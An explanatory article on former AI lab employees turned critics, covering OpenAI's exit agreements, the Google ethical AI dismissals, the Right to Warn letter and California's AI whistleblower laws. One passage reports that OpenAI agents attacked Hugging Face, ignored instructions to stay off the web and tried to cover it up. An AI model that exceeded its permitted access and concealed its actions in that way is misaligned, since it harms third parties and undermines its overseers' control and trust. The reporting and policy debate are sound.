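# Former frontier AI lab employees as public critics, witnesses and advocates

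## What former lab employees may say, and the forms in which they say it

Since 2020, people who resigned or were dismissed from the companies that build the most capable AI systems have become some of the industry's most prominent critics. They have posted on social media, signed open letters, filed court papers, testified before legislators, and published forecasts and technical analyses. The companies know far more than outsiders about what their models can do and how well the safeguards hold, and the law requires them to share little of it. Former employees attract interest partly because they have seen some of this information. What they may repeat depends heavily on their contracts and company shares.

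A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A former employee, here, is someone who was on a lab's staff and then resigned or lost the job. This excludes outside advisers and board members, even those who criticise a lab in much the same words.

Helen Toner is often mistaken for a former OpenAI employee, but she was a director. She sat on the board in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the ground that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, left. As a director, she supervised the company and saw what its executives brought to the board, whereas an employee sees the work itself, usually from inside one team. She also took part in the decision she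 later defended in public, so she speaks partly as a party to the dispute. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity, so the financial pressure that the company put on departing staff could not affect her.

### What binds someone who leaves

Nearly every employee accepts a duty of confidentiality on joining, and it continues after they leave. The duty covers information, so someone bound only by confidentiality may call the company reckless but may not support the charge with an unpublished test result. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, true or false, so someone who has signed one may not call the company reckless even if all the evidence comes from newspapers.

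People in the field treat confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement agreements very differently. In a May 2024 discussion started by the user simeon_c on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, one participant said he had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements about three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk at the office. He thought this was perfectly normal, but found non-disparagement agreements "way more problematic", especially secret ones. Another participant replied that the distinction is less clear in practice, because people who are unsure what an agreement covers tend to share almost nothing about the company.

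Trade-secret law applies in addition to any contract or exit agreement. A former employee who publishes a lab's training methods or gives them to a competitor risks a civil suit and, in serious cases, prosecution.

Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar units, which vest (become the employee's own) over time. Because a private company's shares have no open market, employees can usually sell only in a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges and for which it sets the rules on who can take part. A former employee may therefore own shares worth millions on paper and still need the old employer's cooperation to sell them.

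A subpoena from a court or a legislative committee overrides most of a former employee's contractual duties to stay silent. The recipient has to appear and answer, and the contract is no defence to a charge of contempt. Trade secrets do not normally excuse a witness from answering either, though the judge or committee can seal the record or hear the evidence in a closed session. A former employee who accepts an invitation to testify does not have this protection, because the testimony is voluntary, so witnesses bound by such contracts sometimes ask the committee to subpoena them.

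US law also protects some people who speak unprompted, depending on whom they tell. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had done this. Neither protection covers disclosures to journalists. They also do little to protect a critic's equity, because a company can leave the critic out of its next tender offer without suing them. The critic would then have to bring a retaliation claim and prove the motive.

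In law, a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing through a legally protected channel, while a critic argues in public with whatever protection free speech and the contract allow. The press calls both whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* used the word in June 2024 for a group of OpenAI employees who had gone public with their complaints, though it also placed them in a line of "conscientious objectors" at Meta and Google, which is a more accurate term. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, called Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, a whistleblower. Yet Coxon told her that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, according to Free Press Journal's account of the interview, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His worry, which may be well founded, was about where competition was pushing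 the whole industry, so he was making an argument rather than reporting misconduct.

Whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries lab employees is legal. Thirteen current and former employees made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, has since extended protection to some of these concerns.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

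Until May 2024, the public did not know what OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, because the agreement forbade them to admit it existed. The news site Vox described the terms on May 17, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes on his blog. The agreement also barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the vested equity they had earned at the company.

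This is harsher than it may look to someone outside the technology business. Companies often offer departing employees extra severance pay for a promise of silence, and an employee who declines is no worse off than before. OpenAI offered nothing extra for signing, only permission to keep shares the employee had already earned. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter assumed that the first person to refuse must have meant unvested shares, which anyone who leaves forfeits.

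Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division from 2022, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He later wrote that the exit paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he refused to sign. He told the company he thought the policy was unethical and left without signing.

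TIME put the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose at about $2 million. He gave no dollar amount in the LessWrong thread. He found the equity hard to value but guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and he was not sure he had chosen well. Another participant asked the rest whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done with the money. One replied that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leadership post in AI safety, which would have been a drawback to signing. Sizzltek's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, records that he confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept the shares, though he could not have known this would happen when he refused to sign. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still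 applied.

The day after Vox's first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the exit papers should never have contained a provision for doing so, and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of company documents and published a second, longer report on May 22, which North County Cruisers reproduces. This second report is the best evidence on how the system worked, because it draws on contracts and emails as well as the recollections of unhappy former employees.

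The separation letter required departing staff to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". A second asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

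Most people signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning that it might cancel his shares and warned instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own the shares but would have no way to sell them. Altman could therefore say accurately that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, even though the company could make that equity close to worthless to a person who refused to sign.

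The legal authority for this came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. They gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, and absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Altman signed them on April 10, 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the separation letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disclosure agreement.

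Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. They do not quite prove it, because chief executives sign many documents that lawyers have drafted, and Altman's signature does not show that he read the text. Kwon's account is harder to reconcile with the record. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month before. But Lightcap was still signing exit papers with the old terms on April 29, 2024, and the company changed course only after Vox had published.

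Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that OpenAI executives faced staff questions about the contract on Wednesday, May 22. The next day, OpenAI told former employees in a memo, which NBC Los Angeles published in a CNBC report, that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the contract. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses or the clauses against recruiting its staff, and would drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers.

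The release did not cover anyone whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. People senior enough to negotiate their own departures are the most likely to have such terms, and their criticism would probably matter most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly referred to "a majority" of past employees, not all of them. The memo was also a one-sided statement of what the company would do, not a new contract.

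The bigger omission concerned tender offers. Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used, or planned to use, them to cut off former employees. A spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That answer covers people who join a competitor, but not those who refuse to sign or who criticise the company.

### Exit terms since then

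No leak on the scale of the one in 2024 has shown what the labs' exit contracts contain in 2026. Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from people describing their own departures.

Criticism by former staff is now common at OpenAI, and some of it is about money. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left in July 2026 after eight months to start a company. Within a day he told former colleagues on X that the frontier labs were overvalued and advised those eligible to sell in a tender offer. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Ho holds about $700,000 in shares that he cannot legally sell until OpenAI has gone public and the lockup period, during which insiders may not sell, has ended. His criticism could lower the value of his own shares, which counts in favour of his sincerity, though he also has a new business to promote. His case suggests that a leaver can now attack OpenAI's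 valuation without first giving up his shares, but still depends on the company's timetable for selling them, which may mean a long wait. A stock-market listing would reduce that dependence, since shareholders could sell without a tender offer once the lockup ended.

OpenAI also ended a vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025, during a contest for talent, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic still requires employees to complete six months before any stock vests, and Coxon left after four. According to the headline on Mills's article, he gave up his equity, but this is true in a weaker sense than it was of Kokotajlo, who risked shares that were already his. Coxon gave up shares he would have earned by staying two more months. He still has a financial stake in the industry because he owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before.

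Anthropic also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, along with terms that kept the clauses confidential. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements and would not enforce existing ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Google DeepMind is the least documented of the three. Its parent company is publicly traded, so employees can sell vested shares without asking anyone, and the tender-offer threat does not apply. Confidentiality duties and trade-secret law bind its former staff as they do other companies' former staff.

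### Where they speak

The risks a former employee takes by speaking out depend a good deal on the form they choose. The table shows the general position in the United States.

| Form | Under oath? | Cross-examined? | Can the speaker be sued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | No | No | Yes |
| Op-ed | No | No | Yes, and so can the publisher |
| Open letter | No | No | Yes, each signatory |
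| Amicus brief | No, unless a sworn declaration accompanies it | No | Rarely for defamation; contract claims are possible |
| Written testimony to a legislature | Only if the witness swears to it | No, though members may ask about it | Not for defamation; contract claims are possible if the witness volunteered |
| Oral testimony to a legislature | Sometimes; the committee decides | No, members ask the questions | As for written testimony |
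| Trial testimony | Yes | Yes, by the other side's lawyers | Not for defamation; perjury is a crime |

Former employees face more legal risk but less scrutiny when they post online than when they testify at trial. A company can sue over a post but cannot make its author answer follow-up questions. At trial, the company's lawyers can question a witness until they get the answers they want or the judge stops them, though the company cannot sue the witness for defamation. Posts can also reach more people despite facing less scrutiny. Coxon's resignation post on X drew more than 115 million views, according to Free Press Journal, far more than any court filing is likely to get.

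An amicus brief, a "friend of the court" filing by someone who is not a party to the case, falls in between. The judge has to agree to receive it, so twelve former OpenAI employees had to ask permission in April 2025 to file one in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). The lawyers who draft a brief answer to the court for its contents, and the other side can reply in writing, but nobody can question the people who put their names to it.

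Testimony to Congress resembles trial testimony in some ways, but the questioning is different. Knowingly giving a committee false information can be a crime even when the witness is not under oath, so witnesses have good reason to be careful. But politicians ask the questions, usually in rounds of about five minutes, and a member who likes what a witness says can spend the whole round inviting more of it. The company has no lawyer there to question the witness, as it would at a trial. A trial lawyer may also have the witness's old emails, contract and shareholdings to hand, as former OpenAI staff found when they gave sworn evidence in Musk's case in 2026.

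## Google's ethical AI researchers after their exits in 2020 and 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, lost their jobs within three months of each other, well before ChatGPT made language models famous. Both have criticised the industry ever since. Most later critics from AI labs warn that AI could escape human control, a warning Gebru thinks helps the companies.

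The dispute began with a paper that Gebru wrote with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several colleagues. Some Google employees had asked the team what to consider when building large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Gebru had been answering by forwarding Bender's tweets. She asked Bender whether there was a paper she could cite instead, and they ended up writing one.

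In November 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She replied that she would remove the names if the company told her who had objected and why, and that otherwise she would work out a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, criticising Google's treatment of women and minority staff. On December 2 a vice president, Megan Kacholia, told her that Google was accepting her resignation immediately, and that her message to the list was inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager. According to TIME, Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She had raised the possibility of leaving, but she had attached conditions and set no date, and Google chose the date, so "fired" seems closer to what happened.

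Mitchell then used an automated script to search her work messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on February 19, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by copying out confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell announced the dismissal on Twitter with the words "I'm fired." She and Google disagree about the reason. Google did not publish the findings of its review, so outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was, or whether the same breach would have led Google to dismiss someone who had not been defending Gebru.

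Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a petition protesting against Gebru's removal. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company, but did not concede that Google had fired her. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April 2021.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

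*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out in March 2021 under the names of Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note in the paper, there were seven authors, and an employer required some of them to remove their names.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses the environmental harm of large language models. It cites an estimate that training one large model, with an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It argues that the benefits of such models go mostly to wealthy English speakers, while people in places such as the Maldives and Sudan suffer more from climate change.

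Bender, Gebru and their colleagues also argued that a bigger dataset is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from pages linked on Reddit, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. Developers often filtered web text with lists of forbidden words, which also removed pages by and for gay and transgender people. The researchers recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

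"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument that a language model strings together word patterns from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. The paper warns that fluent errors are dangerous because human readers, who are used to text that somebody meant, supply the missing meaning themselves. It cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" post as a call to attack people.

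Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, set out the company's objections in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks. He also wrote that it ignored too much relevant research, including newer work on making large models more efficient and reducing their biases.

The complaint about efficiency had some substance. David Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the design search behind the 284-tonne figure had emitted about 3 tonnes when Google ran it. They also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, had emitted about 552 tonnes, so emissions on the scale that worried Gebru's group were real by the time its paper was published. Even so, a reviewer would normally deal with missing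 references by asking for another paragraph. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year and had told some authors to strike a positive tone. This makes it hard to believe that the references were the main problem.

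### Work after Google

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year to the day after she lost her job, with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. DAIR's projects include the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which people who label and moderate data for AI companies study their own workplaces. According to WFMU's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), the workers lead the research. Alex Hanna, a sociologist from the Google team, resigned in early 2022 to become DAIR's director of research. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets. She later testified to the US Senate and signed a letter to state attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring.

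In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The first work it cited was "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's four named authors responded within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", which they called imaginary. They said companies' decisions were already causing harm, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted the law to require developers to disclose their training data and companies to show that the products they sell are safe.

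Gebru took the disagreement further in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most things people can do, to a group of overlapping movements whose names form the acronym TESCREAL. These run from transhumanism, the project of improving humans through technology, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. In Truthdig's live discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that listing every person's connections to every movement had become unmanageable. Gebru said she was mainly interested in how eugenics had influenced the AGI movement.

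The history helps explain why some people want to build AGI, but it does not settle whether AGI would be dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, holds that AI might cause human extinction, and his view does not depend on transhumanism. The paper also makes an engineering argument that would hold whatever the movement's origins. Engineers test a product against a stated purpose and stated conditions of use. A system meant to do anything has neither, so nobody can test it adequately.

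Mitchell reached a similar conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), written with three Hugging Face colleagues. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Mitchell and her colleagues ranked systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, a model only processes text and has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use, and then whether to take another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code without human constraint. They argued that the risk to people grows at each level because errors turn into actions that nobody has checked. They cited a 1980 false alarm in which American computers indicated that some 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the error by checking other warning systems. They proposed measures narrower than a pause: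 developers should label the autonomy level of what they sell, build in reliable human control, and verify that a system stays within its limits.

### The extinction warnings of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and two current Anthropic researchers publicly supported him. Gebru's group had been responding to such warnings for years, and most of its replies in 2026 developed arguments it had made in 2023.

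In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Hanna and Bender argued that "doomers" and "boosters" are alike in believing that very powerful autonomous AI is inevitable. In their 2026 newsletter *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney listed calming alternatives to the news. They described a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god", and thought that policymakers who took it seriously were adopting Big Tech's own story. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's complaint that news coverage treats industry insiders as the central experts and puts critics in a "sceptics box".

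Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award that autumn, which brought her more interviews. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules that should restrain it. She proposed holding companies liable under existing laws instead. In a CNN interview reported by the Bulgarian news site Fakti in *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected that framing AI as a security issue removes decisions about it from public debate.

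She gave a fuller account in November to the podcaster Gil Durán. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said she had asked Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and he answered that climate change would not kill every single person, whereas AI could. She interprets such talk as a coded claim that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and disaster if anyone else does. She linked the latest warnings to the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and to the defence contracts they wanted, but she also said the companies were using the same warnings as an excuse not to list. It is difficult to see what evidence could count against her explanation if talk of extinction helps a company both to sell shares and to delay selling them.

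Her argument about lobbying has better support. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* notes that Altman, Musk and others had attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers weeks earlier, where the US government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly. Lennard (2026) adds in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the executives spoke up just as public opposition to data centres was growing.

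This fits the chief executives better than the people who resign. Coxon said that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that he heard executives express it more strongly in private. He could be right about that even if the fear itself is mistaken. Hanna's account of a sincere subculture allows for that possibility, but Gebru's account of marketing does not. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI years ago, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

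Some of the sharpest replies came from the left, where Gebru has many allies. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, accepts that companies exaggerate but argues that the danger is still real. He notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, shortly after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. A company that frightened people to win gentler rules would not want such a bill.

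### Which claims have lasted

The claim that language models work without any reference to meaning has held up worst, at least as a guide to what they can do. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested something close to it in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered position. The model had learned more than which moves tend to follow which, though Othello is a tiny closed world and a philosopher may still deny that the model understands anything. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would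 be hard to do by stitching together remembered phrases. The definition also describes systems trained only to predict text, whereas developers now train their models further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers.

Hype remains a problem. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, made with help from the company's Claude model. The claim was still unverified when Meta's AI chief warned of approaching superintelligence.

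The events of 2026 also make it harder to call the control problem imaginary. In July, some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, where Mitchell had written her warning about autonomous agents, and tried to cover it up. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes them as well coordinated and persistent but not superhuman. Gebru could fairly call these systems "faulty" and "unreliable", since they ignored explicit instructions to stay off the web. Her critics would reply that a faulty system capable of planning a break-in is what worries them. The incident does not show that extinction is likely, but it is awkward for anyone who treats loss of control as a distraction from present harms, because in this case loss of control was itself a present harm.

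The arguments about data have held up better. The leading labs still do not publish what they train on, so outsiders can't check whose views the models absorb. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru repeated that the internet represents "hegemonic views" and that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. The warning about fluent text has also held up. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Gebru told The Markup that she objects to calling models intelligent partly because the word lets companies escape responsibility for building safe systems, an objection that does not depend on how capable the models are.

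The evidence on energy is mixed. The 284-tonne estimate was far too high, and Dean was right that developers could make training more efficient. But the International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030, with AI as the main cause.

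## From the "Right to Warn" letter to whistleblower clauses in state laws

California's whistleblower statute protects employees who report illegal acts. It would not have helped Timnit Gebru when Google objected to her paper on the dangers of language models, because the paper did not report any. Thirteen current and former AI lab employees complained about this gap in the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Legislators have since tried to close it, usually with narrower protections than the signatories wanted.

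The group published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI. Five former OpenAI employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The remaining signers were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current lab employee to sign by name. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to cancel departing employees' equity less than two weeks earlier, but the current employees who signed evidently did not yet feel safe giving their names.

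The signers argued that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns publicly. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law does not help much because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". If a researcher had found in 2024 that a new model gave useful advice on making a pathogen, and managers planned to release it anyway, the researcher would have had no violation to report, because no US statute required the company to test the model or hold it back.

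The "Right to Warn" letter addressed its requests to AI companies, not legislators. It asked them to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to stop using vested equity to punish such criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and for employees to be free to raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

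The most contentious request was that labs not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that employees should use the anonymous route first, once it existed. A company could still object that the employee would decide when a route had failed. An employee may well call it a failure if the board hears the warning and disagrees. None of the laws discussed below protects disclosure to the public.

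### The complaint to the SEC

The following month the Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employment agreements were illegal. According to the Post, the agreements made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower awards and get OpenAI's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities.

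The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bans using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting securities violations. The SEC adopted the rule in 2011, after Congress created the agency's whistleblower programme. The rule covers threats to enforce such an agreement as well as enforcement, so OpenAI could break it without suing a former employee. It also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

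It was still an awkward tool for people worried about AI, because a researcher who thought a model was dangerous would have to argue that the company had misled investors about the danger.

On July 22 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Sam Altman with twelve questions. The letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), cites press reports based on the OpenAI exit documents, the June letter and the SEC complaint, so its questions are easy to trace back to insiders. The senators asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and remove terms that let it exclude critics from tender offers. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed the same rules itself.

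Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson had already told the Post that the company had made "important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". In early August Altman repeated this on X and said OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. Neither statement mentioned tender offers. In October the company published its internal policy on raising concerns, so outsiders could see for the first time what it promised its staff. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, thought that even the changes the senators wanted would not end the habit of silence the old agreements had created.

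### The fight over SB 1047

Meanwhile, former staff had a bill to support, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them over serious harm. Its whistleblower section covered employees, contractors, advisers and board members, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. They could have reported a risk of serious harm before any harm occurred.

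OpenAI opposed the bill in August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that rules on the national security risks of AI should come from the federal government. Kokotajlo and Saunders replied a day later. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, and that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when an actual bill appeared. They did not expect Congress to act, and pointed out that if it did, a federal law could override California's.

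They have been right so far on that last point, as Congress had still not passed a federal AI law more than two years later. Kwon's prediction that companies would leave went untested because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. He also thought it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, such as critical infrastructure, and might give the public a false sense of security. None of his objections concerned the whistleblower protections. He appointed a panel of experts to suggest an alternative, and in June 2025 the panel recommended whistleblower protections for employees, contractors and third parties.

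### What SB 53 protects

Early drafts of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, offered similarly broad protection, for which an employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the final vote, replaced this with a much narrower clause.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He thought some people would use the protection unfairly if too many had it, which may be a sensible concern. It is difficult to tell who asked for which change, because Wiener said he could not remember the details and his office declined to name the people involved. Newsom signed the law on September 29, and it took effect in January 2026.

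SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, published in January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Labs rarely publish how much computing they use, so the true number may have been higher.

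California already protected employees who report violations of the law to a government agency. SB 53 expands what they can report by giving AI developers new legal duties. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who sees the company mislead the public about its safety testing can now report this to the attorney general.

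Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI notes that the phrase could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Covered employees may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, and the company may not prevent this by contract. This partly meets the June 2024 letter's request about agreements, but it protects only disclosures through these channels, while the letter also called for freedom to criticise in public.

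The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack, however large, does not count if a person directs the model to carry it out.

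The Public Press concluded that SB 53 protects employees only after harm has occurred, unless they can predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the outlet that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". This slightly overstates the problem, because a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof, and anyone on staff can report a broken rule whether or not it has hurt anyone. But an employee deciding whether to risk a career would still have to estimate whether a new kind of failure might kill 50 people or only 40, and many would sensibly keep quiet.

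Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and tell their directors about reports every quarter. The June 2024 letter requested a similar anonymous process, but one that also involved an independent organisation. The Institute for Law & AI found that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore be unprotected if the company worked out who had sent it.

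An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have done the same anyway, which matters because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not help her even if she is right, because harm to children from a chatbot would not normally count as a catastrophic risk, and she would have to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

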